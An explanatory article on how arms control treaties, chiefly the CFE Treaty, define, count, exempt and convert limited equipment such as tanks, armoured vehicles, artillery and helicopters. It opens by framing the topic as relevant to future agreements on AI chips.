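# How arms control treaties define the equipment they limit, and what this means for AI chips

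## What treaty-limited equipment is and why its definition matters

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, capped the number of armoured vehicles that NATO and Warsaw Pact armies could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet MT-LB, a lightly armoured tracked carrier, counted against the cap if it had seats for an infantry squad, but not if the seats had been replaced with welded-in ammunition racks.

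Treaty-limited equipment is the equipment that counts against a treaty's numerical ceilings. A ceiling has no meaning until the parties agree on what to count. Two governments could both accept a limit of 30,000 armoured combat vehicles but expect it to allow very different armies, if one counts only vehicles that carry infantry into battle and the other counts any armoured motor vehicle. The treaty doesn't limit anything outside the agreed definition, so disputes over wording are usually about how many weapons each side keeps.

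Before the CFE talks, European negotiators spent about fifteen years, until February 1989, trying to cap troop numbers without producing limits that anyone could verify. The CFE talks focused on equipment instead and finished in 20 months. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which President George H. W. Bush sent to the Senate with the treaty, lists definitions and counting rules first among the difficult technical issues.

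The question now arises for AI chips partly because researchers have proposed agreements that would restrain AI development by capping or registering the chips it runs on. It also arises because President Trump has said that he and President Xi agree that guardrails for AI are good, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. No treaty yet requires chips to be counted, but the parties to one that did would first have to agree on which chips count, and when.

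### The agreements and where they stand

The CFE Treaty limited five categories of equipment and set the same ceilings for each of two groups, the NATO members and the Warsaw Pact members: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could hold more than about a third of the two groups' combined total, so the limit for tanks was 13,300 per state. In practice, only the Soviet Union was large enough for this rule to constrain it. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 items, but notes that estimates start at 50,000 depending on the period. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) gives a figure of more than 72,000, along with over 5,500 on-site inspections.

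The treaty still exists, but most of its parties have suspended it. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO responded that its members in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary". The Netherlands keeps the official record, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists 29 remaining parties, of which 26 have given notice of suspension, most recently Kazakhstan in December 2025. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine have not, though according to Graef, Ukraine in effect stopped implementing the treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022. Several governments, including the United States and France, wrote that they suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing so that they could resume it later.

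A definition figured in the first reason Russia gave for leaving the CFE Treaty, although disputes over tanks and carriers did not end the treaty. The treaty defined its two groups of states by reference to the alliance treaties of 1948, 1949 and 1955, and listed the members by name. The groups stayed the same when former Warsaw Pact states joined NATO, and Russia complained that NATO was getting around its group ceilings as a result. An adapted treaty of 1999 would have replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force.

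The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It covered their long-range nuclear forces: launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles, launchers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. Each side could have 2,400 of these in total, due to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings within the total for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The US Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

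START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, also limited warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, counted under the treaty's own rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over the Soviet Union's obligations. The treaty was in force from December 1994 until it expired in December 2009.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in Prague in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Russia suspended implementation in February 2023. In September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed that both sides keep to these limits for a year after the treaty ran out. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

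Nothing has replaced it. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters reported no timetable and no plan for arms control talks. Trump wants a new deal that includes China. The obvious difficulty, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), is that China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) sees growing uncertainty about future American and Russian force levels.

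The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) differs from all of these because it bans weapons outright instead of setting ceilings, and obliges its parties to declare and destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in January 1993, has been in force since April 1997, and has more than 190 parties. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any party had declared by then. Since many toxic chemicals also have civilian uses, the convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, and uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what governments must declare and open to inspection. Some scheduled chemicals are legal to make and sell. The wider term "covered item" therefore fits the CWC better than "treaty-limited equipment", because it includes any object that a treaty's obligations apply to, whether the treaty limits it, bans it or only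 requires states to declare it.

### Six working parts

Arms control agreements that limit equipment use some version of six provisions: a definition, a list of types, a counting rule, exemptions, a way to remove items from the count, and a procedure for updating the rules and settling disputes. The CFE Treaty has unusually full versions of all six.

The CFE Treaty defines an attack helicopter as a combat helicopter that can fire guided weapons and has an integrated system for aiming them. That part of the rule describes equipment and role without using numbers. Other definitions add technical parameters, which are measurable thresholds such as the 100-millimetre calibre at which a gun or mortar counts as artillery.

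The type list, in a protocol to the treaty, names the existing models in each category, and the parties exchanged photographs and technical data for them at signature. An inspector therefore only has to recognise a listed model, not decide whether it meets the definition. The protocol also names models that the treaty covers but does not limit. These include "look-alikes", vehicles built on the chassis of a limited troop carrier and similar to it from outside, but unable to carry an infantry squad. States had to report look-alikes because otherwise nobody could tell a park full of them from a violation.

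The counting rule determines when an item that meets the definition is added to a party's total, how much it adds and who is responsible for it. The State Department's analysis, which accompanied the White House letter, gives two examples of the count departing from the definition. Battle tanks in paramilitary forces counted even though they were not "in service with the conventional armed forces" in the treaty's sense. Up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters of two special versions were in service but did not count.

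Who is responsible for the item can matter as much. The negotiators first planned a binding limit of 40,000 tanks for all of Europe, but realized that one extra tank in one country would put all 22 states in breach. They moved the figure to the preamble, where it is not binding, and made each state responsible only for its own declared share of its group's ceiling.

Exemptions take out items that do meet the definition. The treaty text, on the site of FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, has seven:

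- equipment still in manufacture
- equipment used only for research and development
- historical collections
- decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal
- equipment awaiting export
- certain armoured vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces
- equipment crossing the area in transit for no more than seven days

Each exemption is reasonable, but a state could also use it to avoid counting a tank or a carrier. The drafters recognized this, so they required any state that reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two consecutive annual exchanges to explain why if another party asked.

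A state with more equipment than its ceiling allows must remove the excess. The protocol on reductions allowed states to cut equipment apart, blow it up, deform it or smash it. Within quotas, they could also convert tanks to civilian use, use vehicles as targets or turn aircraft into drones. Conversion in general means physically altering an item, by an agreed procedure, so that it no longer counts. The MT-LB with its welded racks is an example. Each state had to complete a quarter of its reductions within 16 months of entry into force, 60 per cent within 28 months and the rest within 40. Other parties could inspect any reduction, with no limit on the number of inspections, and the host could not refuse.

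Finally, treaties include procedures for updating their rules. A consultative body is a standing group in which the parties settle disputes and update technical rules. The CFE Treaty has the Joint Consultative Group, New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the CWC has a full international organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under the CFE Treaty, adding a new model to the type list did not count as an amendment. A state that brought a new model into service had to notify the others, and the list then had to be updated within 60 days. Anything beyond minor technical matters needed an amendment that every party ratified.

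The Joint Consultative Group decides by consensus, meaning that no state objects, so it cannot rule against a member that objects to the ruling. The State Department's analysis describes what happens if a state fields a new vehicle without reporting it. Other states may raise the matter, and the state that fielded the vehicle has to explain. If the explanation does not satisfy them, they may take whatever action the treaty and international law allow. This system works for honest disagreements, but much less well against a state determined to evade the treaty.

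### Two kinds of error

The CFE drafters worried that a definition could miss equipment that matters or include equipment that doesn't. Their technical parameters for a battle tank include a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and the State Department's analysis describes a hypothetical future vehicle with a smaller but more capable gun, which would do a tank's job without meeting the definition. An armoured ambulance can be an ordinary personnel carrier with a red cross on the side, so a definition based on armour and cross-country mobility would include it. The treaty expressly excludes such ambulances, citing the Geneva Convention.

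Fixing a definition that is too narrow tends to make it too wide, and vice versa. A lower calibre threshold would cover the imagined light tank, but also vehicles that nobody had meant to call tanks. If a treaty exempts harmless items, a state can try to pass off harmful ones as exempt, which is presumably why the look-alike rule depends on how a vehicle is built and not on what its owner says it is for. These errors also affect states differently. A state gains when the definition misses equipment it owns, but if its harmless vehicles count, it must scrap them or give up something more useful. Each side therefore has its own reasons for finding a draft definition too wide or too narrow.

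### What satellites and inspectors can see

A rule is of little use if the other side cannot check it. States have two basic ways to check: national technical means, which are their own instruments for watching from a distance, chiefly satellites, and on-site inspection, which puts people next to the equipment. SALT II relied on national technical means alone. This is one reason its main ceiling applied to launchers and bombers, since satellites can find missile silos but cannot count the warheads on each missile. The CFE Treaty used both methods and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), prohibited concealment that impedes satellites. Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after they had arrived in the country.

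All this favours definitions based on features that inspectors can see from outside or measure, such as tracks, calibre and the number of launch tubes, rather than a gun's accuracy or its owner's intentions. Inspectors under the CFE Treaty had wide access, but it did not automatically extend to small containers or to buildings with doors less than two metres wide. These exceptions mattered very little for a treaty about equipment as large as tanks and aircraft. Inspectors under the CWC have a harder task because a chemical's purpose is not visible, but the treaty's schedules of chemicals give them something more definite to look for.

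Treaty parties have sometimes chosen a number they could check over an accurate one. According to the Arms Control Association, New START inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect one warhead on the way down. The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still tell how many there were. This method would not have worked for bombers, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on board. The treaty therefore counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20.

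## How the CFE Treaty defined tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery

Article II of the CFE Treaty defines 25 terms, including the five kinds of equipment that the treaty limits. For tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, it first gives a general definition, which describes the item by its role or design and contains no numbers. It then adds technical parameters that anyone could check by measuring and weighing the item. A separate protocol names the models that met the definitions in 1990.

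### The battle tank

The general definition describes a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that the crew aims directly at armoured and other targets. The tank has high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection, is not mainly meant to carry troops, and serves as the principal weapon of tank formations. Most people would recognise a tank from this description, but two governments could still disagree about whether a light tank has a "high level" of protection.

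Under the treaty, a battle tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. The negotiators used these figures to sort the vehicles that armies already owned. According to the State Department analysis that accompanied the White House letter, every tank on the 1990 list meets them.

Under the treaty, a tank's gun must turn full circle, so vehicles with a gun fixed in the hull do not count as tanks. The Soviet ISU-152, an assault gun from the Second World War, weighed about 46 tonnes but had no turret, so the parties listed it as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", a class of armoured combat vehicle. The weight threshold separates light tanks from heavier ones. The American M-24, a light tank of the 1940s, is also listed as a heavy armament combat vehicle, but Norway's NM-116, an M-24 rebuilt with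 a larger gun, is listed as a tank. Both have tracks, a turret and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, so the rebuild presumably took the NM-116 over the weight threshold.

Since so much can depend on a few hundred kilograms, the treaty also says what to weigh. Unladen weight leaves out:

- ammunition
- fuel, oil and lubricants
- spare parts, tools and accessories
- the crew and their personal kit
- removable snorkelling equipment, for driving through deep water
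- removable reactive armour, which consists of explosive blocks that blow outwards to disrupt an incoming warhead

A vehicle can weigh a tonne or two more in battle than in a depot. Without an agreed rule, its owner could weigh it empty, a rival could weigh it fully loaded, and both could honestly report different results. An army could also remove armour before an inspection and bolt it back on afterwards. Excluding everything removable prevents this, because the counted weight stays the same whatever the crew adds or takes off. The drawback is that a 16-tonne vehicle with two tonnes of removable armour stays below the threshold, even though it would go into battle at 18 tonnes.

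The last clause of the definition also counts as a battle tank any wheeled fighting vehicle "entering into service" that meets all the other criteria. The drafters had one vehicle in mind, Italy's Centauro, which was then in development. The negotiators had agreed that it would count as a tank once the Italian forces received it. The drafters worded the clause generally so that it would also cover other countries' wheeled tanks. It did not affect wheeled gun vehicles already in service, such as France's AMX-10RC, which the parties listed as a heavy armament combat vehicle. Settling the matter early was probably easier for Italy too, since it had no Centauros in service that it might have to scrap.

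### When the description and the numbers disagree

A new vehicle could do a tank's job without meeting one of the treaty's numerical criteria. The State Department told the Senate that the general definition would then take precedence over the numbers, citing the layout of the text, where the paragraph with the numbers is indented beneath the definition. On this reading, the numbers are for classifying the vehicles of 1990, while the general definition also covers later ones. The department gave the example of a vehicle with a smaller but more capable gun, which "might very well be deemed a battle tank". Other states could raise such a vehicle in the Joint Consultative Group or at a conference of the parties.

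No sentence in the treaty gives the description priority over the numbers, however. A government that had built such a vehicle could point out that Article II describes battle tanks as tracked vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and that even the clause on wheeled vehicles requires them to meet all the other criteria. It could add that the numbers would be pointless if the description were enough. These arguments are reasonable, and the American reading was one government's explanation to its own legislature, not a joint statement by the 22 signatories.

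Even if everyone accepted the American reading, the other states would struggle to act on it. The State Department expected the Joint Consultative Group to change the parameters by consensus, but the state that built the vehicle is a member and can object. The change would also need a full amendment unless it counted as a minor technical matter. A government whose tank total would rise by several hundred under a new calibre threshold could reasonably deny that the change was minor, even though it may look like a technical detail. Under the treaty text, as reproduced by FAS, three states acting together can force a conference on a proposed amendment, and it must open within 21 days of their request. The conference cannot adopt the amendment if any state objects.

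Because the general definition takes precedence, other states have grounds to challenge an owner and a forum in which to do so, but they cannot force the owner to give in. The Centauro rule worked because Italy agreed to it. No tank with a small but superior gun has tested the system, since the main tanks of NATO countries and Russia have guns of 120 and 125 millimetres.

### Three classes of armoured combat vehicle

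The treaty defines an armoured combat vehicle very broadly, as a self-propelled vehicle with armoured protection and cross-country capability. It then divides these vehicles into three classes, mainly by whether they carry an infantry squad and by the size of their gun.

| Class | Infantry squad | Main weapon | Minimum unladen weight | Examples on the 1990 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Yes | As a rule, under 20 mm | None | M113, Saxon, BTR-60 |
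| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Yes, normally able to fire from inside | Cannon of at least 20 mm, sometimes with an antitank missile launcher | None | Bradley, Marder, BMP-2 |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | No | Direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm | 6 tonnes | Scorpion, AMX-10RC, PT-76 |

Versions of the same vehicle can fall on different sides of the 20-millimetre threshold. Britain's AFV 432 is listed as a personnel carrier, but the version with a Rarden cannon is listed as an infantry fighting vehicle. The Dutch YPR-765 is also on both lists, and the version with a 25-millimetre cannon is listed as a fighting vehicle.

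A vehicle's class determines which ceilings apply to it. Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to each group, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles. If a state fitted bigger cannon to its personnel carriers, its total number of armoured combat vehicles would stay the same, but more of them would count toward the 18,000 limit.

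A vehicle that carries a squad stays in the first two classes even if it has a very large gun. The Soviet BMP-3, for example, has a 100-millimetre gun but is still listed as an infantry fighting vehicle. It is not a tank under the general definition because its main purpose is to carry infantry, and it is not a heavy armament combat vehicle because that class covers only vehicles that do not fit the others.

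The three classes also leave out scout vehicles that have a 30-millimetre cannon but no room for a squad, such as Britain's Scimitar. Its close relative, the Scorpion, has a 76-millimetre gun and is on the 1990 list of heavy armament combat vehicles, but the Scimitar is not on any of the lists. The State Department held, as it did for tanks, that the broad general definition takes precedence over the three classes. Another party could have cited that view to argue that the Scimitar counted, but the parties left it off anyway.

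### Artillery and the Soviet antitank gun

The general definition of artillery covers large-calibre systems that attack ground targets mainly by indirect fire, meaning fire at targets the crew usually cannot see. The only parameter is a minimum calibre of 100 millimetres, which applies to guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers.

The treaty sets no minimum weight or range for artillery, so a towed 120-millimetre mortar counts as much toward the ceiling as the Soviet 2S7, a self-propelled 203-millimetre gun. An 81-millimetre mortar does not count. The rule is therefore a crude measure of military power, but it is easy to check, since an inspector only needs to measure the bore.

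Some antitank guns can also fire indirectly, so the drafters added a clause that counts any future large-calibre direct-fire system with a "secondary effective indirect fire capability" against the artillery ceilings. They wanted to stop states from building howitzers under another name. According to the State Department's analysis, no such systems existed when the parties signed, but that claim depended on a compromise over one Soviet gun.

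The analysis gives the gun's name as the T-10. This is almost certainly a mistake for the T-12, since the T-12 was the Soviet army's towed 100-millimetre antitank gun and the T-10 was a heavy tank. Neither name is on the artillery list. The gun met the calibre threshold and could fire indirectly, but the negotiators left it out because its indirect fire was relatively inaccurate. They did list the BS-3 field gun, an older Soviet weapon of the same calibre.

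Whether the treaty limited the gun therefore depended on its accuracy, which inspectors cannot see. They never had to judge it because the negotiators had already left the gun off the list. A new antitank gun would be harder to classify, since the treaty does not say how accurate indirect fire must be to count as "effective".

### Lists, photographs and the type rule

The names are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990). The left column of each list generally shows NATO equipment and the right column Warsaw Pact equipment, although the protocol does not say so. The Soviet T-72 is in both columns because united Germany inherited East German tanks a few weeks before the signing.

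The negotiators tied each list of limited equipment to the matching definition in Article II. The tank list ranges from the T-34 of the Second World War to the M-1 and the T-80, and each vehicle of these types counts as one tank.

The lists mostly give only basic types, but a type rule extends each entry to every version of that type, so "M-60" also covers the M-60A1, the M-60A1 Rise/Passive and the M-60A3. According to the US analysis of the protocol, hosted on the Federation of American Scientists' site, a version counts even if it can no longer do the job of the original, unless the protocol makes an exception for it, as it does for listed look-alikes. The rule is deliberately strict so that a state cannot take a tank out of the count by giving it a new designation, removing some equipment and calling it a training vehicle. It also counts some harmless variants until their owner persuades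 every other party to agree to an exception.

Each party chose one version of each type as an "exemplar" to represent the others in the photographs that went with the lists, and showed it from the side, the front and above. Versions that looked no different from outside did not need their own photographs. The photographs had to be black and white and measure 13 by 18 centimetres. The vehicle had to fill at least 80 per cent of the frame in one direction, with a gauge marked in half-metre sections for scale.

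The technical data that came with the photographs closely followed the definitions. For tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles, states reported the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. For personnel carriers, they reported the type and calibre of any weapons but not the weight, which is not part of that definition. Each state was responsible only for the accuracy of its own data, and agreeing to the lists did not mean accepting another state's data. States could therefore still dispute whether a vehicle weighed 16.4 tonnes.

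A state that brings a new type or version into service in the treaty area must send photographs and data with its notification. The parties then have 60 days to begin updating the lists, but the protocol sets no deadline for finishing. The Joint Consultative Group makes the update by consensus, and no parliament has to ratify it.

The need for consensus is less of a weakness for the list than for the parameters, because the ceilings apply to every tank that meets the definition in Article II, whether or not it is listed. A state that blocks an entry makes inspections more awkward but gains no legal right to leave the vehicle out of its total. The parties can update the list fairly easily, but the numerical criteria that determine what belongs on it are much harder to change.

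### A 15-tonne vehicle with a tank gun

Suppose a party to the treaty brings a new tracked vehicle into service. It weighs 15 tonnes unladen, has a 105-millimetre gun in a turret that rotates 360 degrees, and carries a crew of four and no infantry. The design is realistic, since the French AMX-13 light tank weighed about as much and some versions had a 105-millimetre gun. Classifying the new vehicle under the treaty takes several tests.

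1. The type rule comes first. If the vehicle is a version of a listed type, it belongs to that type. An updated AMX-13, for instance, would be a heavy armament combat vehicle, because that is where the parties listed the AMX-13. This vehicle is new, so the definitions apply.
2. As a tank, it passes on tracks, calibre and traverse but is 1.5 tonnes too light. Another state could still invoke the general definition, but at 15 tonnes the vehicle hardly has a high level of protection, and if the owner uses it for reconnaissance it is not the main weapon of a tank formation either.
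3. It has armour and can drive across country, so it is an armoured combat vehicle. It carries no squad, which excludes the first two classes. Its gun is larger than 75 millimetres and its weight is above 6 tonnes, so it is a heavy armament combat vehicle.
4. It is not artillery under the general definition, since its gun is mainly for direct fire. If the gun also turned out to be effective at indirect fire, the clause on future systems would count it against the artillery ceiling. Article II does not explain whether the vehicle would then count twice.

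A state that owns a new type of heavy armament combat vehicle reports it and sends the photographs and data, and the parties begin to update the list. Each vehicle in service also counts toward the whole group's limit of 1,500 for this class and toward the two wider ceilings for armoured vehicles. The low sub-ceiling may be the best protection against a state that builds light tanks just under the weight line, since a group could have only 1,500 of them but 20,000 battle tanks.

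Small changes to the design would change how the vehicle is classified. If the owner welded on two tonnes of armour, the vehicle would weigh 17 tonnes unladen, meet all the parameters and probably count as a tank. Adding two tonnes of removable reactive armour would not affect its classification. If the owner instead replaced the gun with a better 60-millimetre one, the vehicle would be below the minimum calibre for both tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles, and would fall into the same gap as the Scimitar. The other parties would then have to rely on the general definitions, and the owner could block any decision to change the numbers.

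### Later vehicles and proposals to reuse the definitions

Some of the vehicles that armies bought after 1990 were of kinds that the treaty's drafters had probably not imagined. The Mastiff is a heavy six-wheeled patrol vehicle that the British army bought in the 2000s to protect soldiers from mines and roadside bombs. Figures from the UK Ministry of Defence (2017) include it among armoured combat vehicles and show the number of Mastiffs rising from 72 to 222 between 2016 and 2017. Britain's total for the category grew by 11 per cent over the same period, mainly because of this increase.

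The ministry does not explain the increase, but it notes that the figures exclude equipment outside Europe, for example in Afghanistan. The number would therefore rise when vehicles came home, even if Britain bought no new ones.

The Mastiff shows that the treaty could cover a new vehicle without new wording. The definition of a personnel carrier depends on armour, mobility and the ability to carry an infantry squad, but sets no minimum weight and does not require a gun. The Mastiff also shows that the count is a poor measure of military strength. The treaty was meant to prevent surprise attacks and large offensives, and adding 150 mine-resistant patrol vehicles did not make an army much better at launching either.

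The British case was fairly easy, because Britain was reporting its own vehicles and had no evident wish to hide them. New Russian equipment would have been a harder test, but Russia stopped supplying data when it suspended the treaty in December 2007, so the parties could not see how well the lists covered it.

The parties kept the same five categories in the adapted treaty of 1999 (Tractatenblad, 2001). The 1996 arms control agreement that followed the Dayton peace accords for Bosnia and Herzegovina also uses them. Under that agreement, the parties destroyed 6,580 heavy weapons, according to Simonet.

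The war in Ukraine has renewed interest in the definitions. Simonet suggests that they could serve as terms of reference for post-war limits there, if negotiators add drones. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The future of European arms control* finds that the war has confirmed the importance of all five categories. Graef (2025) stresses the problems that drones and long-range precision strikes pose for arms control. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* (2024) starts from the CFE categories and proposes considering a longer list of additions, including hypersonic missiles, autonomous weapons and cyber weapons.

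The CFE method would suit some of these much better than others. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so a large armed drone with fixed wings arguably meets it already. A cyber weapon would be a poor fit because it has no physical features, such as calibre or unladen weight, to measure or photograph.

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) is more cautious about copying. He argues that agreements based on a template are easier to draft but less likely to suit the particular rivalry. He also holds that states can verify large objects more easily than small ones, and that committees to settle definitional questions and adapt to new technology can help an agreement last longer. The CFE Treaty had such a committee but still broke down, for reasons other than how it defined a tank.

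In a 2026 post for the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, *European Conventional Arms Control*, Lippert suggests that a future agreement might limit where states can place drones above a certain weight. Its drafters would then have to define a drone's unladen weight and decide whether that includes the battery or fuel, and any bomb carried under the wing.

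## Look-alike vehicles and modified aircraft under the CFE Treaty

Armies often buy one armoured hull in several versions. The basic vehicle carries infantry, and others serve as command posts, mortar carriers or radio vehicles. The versions can be hard to tell apart from outside. The CFE Treaty covers many of the other versions as look-alikes but does not limit them.

An owner could therefore legally remove a vehicle from the count by changing what was inside it. The treaty had comparable procedures for some helicopters, training aircraft and tanks, but these procedures differed widely in how much the owner had to remove and how closely other states could check.

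### Why most versions count anyway

Under the type rule, a vehicle that could not carry troops still counted unless its version was on the look-alike list. The list included only one version of the Soviet BTR-40 carrier, the BTR-40 CP (presumably a command post). Any other BTR-40 counted, even if its owner had replaced the seats with radios.

Under this rule, the owner has to obtain an exception for the disputed item, whereas normally a state that alleges a treaty violation has to show that the item falls under the limit.

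The look-alike list in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the protocol has well over a hundred entries, many of them command posts and radio vehicles. The American M106, an M113 carrier with a 107-millimetre mortar, is on the look-alike list, but its mortar is on the artillery list and counts as artillery. The M125, a similar vehicle with an 81-millimetre mortar, does not count in any category, because its mortar is too small to be artillery under the treaty. Heavy armament combat vehicles have no look-alike list, so every version counts.

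### The MT-LB bargain

The MT-LB, the tracked carrier with the welded ammunition racks, was a much bigger issue than the BTR-40 CP. East European armies used it to carry infantry. The Soviet army did so mainly in the north, where the vehicle handled snow and ice well, and used most of its MT-LBs to tow antitank guns. The treaty did not limit those guns, and the Soviet negotiators insisted that it should not list the MT-LB or cover it in any way.

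NATO had reason to refuse, since a gun tractor with seats for a squad can serve as a troop carrier once the gun is unhitched. The Soviet Union then proposed to alter its tractors so that they could no longer carry a squad. NATO accepted, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to count every unaltered MT-LB.

The terms are in a footnote to the list of personnel carriers. The owner had to remove the squad seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor in at least six places. It had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to finish the work, and could do it anywhere, not only at the declared reduction sites where inspectors had a right to be present.

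At signature, the Soviet Union reported that it had 10,200 MT-LBs and had altered all but 1,300 of them. The 8,900 altered vehicles were look-alikes from the start, before any inspector had the right to look inside one. They did not count towards the ceilings or add to the number of vehicles the Soviet Union had to destroy. If they had counted, they would have made up almost 30 per cent of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to the whole Warsaw Pact group.

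The alteration was probably easy to undo. The footnote did not require the owner to destroy the seats, so a workshop could cut half a dozen welds, remove the racks and put the seats back. The right-hand seats could stay in place, perhaps because a gun tractor also has to carry the gun's crew.

Most equipment removed from the count had to meet a stricter standard than the altered MT-LBs did. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* requires owners to rule out any further military use or restoration, unless the protocol itself provides otherwise. The altered MT-LBs remained army vehicles and went on towing guns. NATO could not easily demand more, because the new racks kept infantry out about as effectively as the fittings in many of NATO's own look-alikes.

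The time needed to restore many vehicles also gave some protection. A dozen restored vehicles would hardly matter, and 100 workshops each restoring one a day would need about three months to restore 8,900. That would give other states some chance of noticing.

### What an inspector could check

Inspectors could approach most equipment only closely enough to confirm the number and type of items. They had wider rights over look-alikes. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could confirm that a vehicle was unable to carry a squad and require the escorts to open its doors and hatches. They had to look in from outside, and the escorts could cover sensitive equipment.

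Inspectors could bring torches and tape measures, and each state had to supply a photograph of the interior of its look-alikes, showing the feature that made them look-alikes. By comparing the photograph with the vehicle, inspectors should have been able to tell whether an MT-LB's racks were in place on the day of the visit, but they could not tell how quickly the owner could remove them.

Inspectors might also never reach the vehicle, which was a larger weakness. States had to accept a quota of inspections at units that held limited equipment, but not at units that held only look-alikes. Other states could still request a challenge inspection, which covers an area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse. If an army altered every MT-LB in a regiment that had no other limited equipment, inspectors could therefore no longer insist on visiting that regiment.

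### Helicopters without guided weapons

The treaty puts combat helicopters into three categories. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache, count towards its limits in every version. Multi-purpose attack helicopters, such as the British Lynx, also count. Combat support helicopters do not, although they may carry weapons such as machine guns and unguided rockets for self-defence or for suppressing an area. The main difference between attack and combat support helicopters is whether they can use guided weapons.

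Some types, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the British Wessex, are on both the multi-purpose and the combat support lists. For these, the parties let states classify each helicopter individually instead of by type. If a state has both versions of a type, any helicopter of that type with equipment for guided weapons counts toward the limit.

An owner can recategorise a multi-purpose helicopter as a combat support helicopter by removing that equipment. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* names two groups of parts:

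- mounts and launchers made specifically for guided weapons
- the integrated systems for controlling and aiming guided weapons, including their wiring

If a mount is part of the airframe, the owner may leave it there but must make it unusable for guided weapons. A helicopter that never had any of these parts only needs certification. Specialised attack helicopters cannot use the procedure, so an Apache counts even if its owner removes every missile fitting.

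The procedure has several steps:

1. At least 42 days before converting the first helicopter of a type, the owner sends the other parties a diagram of the guided-weapon systems and a list of the parts to be removed. It also sends photographs of each part in place and of the same spot without it.
2. The owner removes the parts by whatever technical means it likes. Other states have no right to watch.
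3. The owner presents the helicopter for certification. Other states may inspect it, and the owner can neither refuse nor plead that it has used up a quota.
4. Within seven days of certification, the owner reports the type and serial number of each helicopter and the unit or location it is going to.
5. The other parties have 30 days to raise an ambiguity. If none does, the helicopter leaves the count.

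The manufacturer's serial number must be stamped permanently into a main structural part of the airframe, so that an inspector can check years later that the helicopter is the one the owner certified. The inspector also has the right to examine its interior again.

The right to raise an ambiguity is unusually strong. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, which the US government prepared, points out that a single state could delay or even prevent a recategorization by raising a question and never accepting an answer. The parties could discuss the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, but the objecting state could block a decision there too, because the group decides by consensus. In a dispute over a new kind of tank, the same rule can protect the tank's owner.

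Under these rules, every version of the Mi-24, a specialised attack helicopter, should have counted, but the Soviet Union obtained an exemption for up to 100 Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks. The exempt helicopters had to carry equipment for reconnaissance, spotting, or taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. The protocol did not require the owner to remove any weapons from them. It relied on the cap and on internal inspections to confirm that the special equipment was still there. Any Mi-24R or Mi-24K beyond the first 100 counted, however it was equipped. Even if the Soviet Union had turned all 100 back into ordinary attack helicopters, the addition would have equalled only 5 per cent of its group's ceiling of 2,000.

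### Trainers that could fight

Air forces often train pilots in a two-seat version of a fighter, and many of these aircraft can also carry weapons. The treaty counts them as combat aircraft. It does not count aircraft designed for basic flying training, even if they have limited armament. For example, it lists version A of the Alpha Jet as a combat aircraft and version E as a primary trainer.

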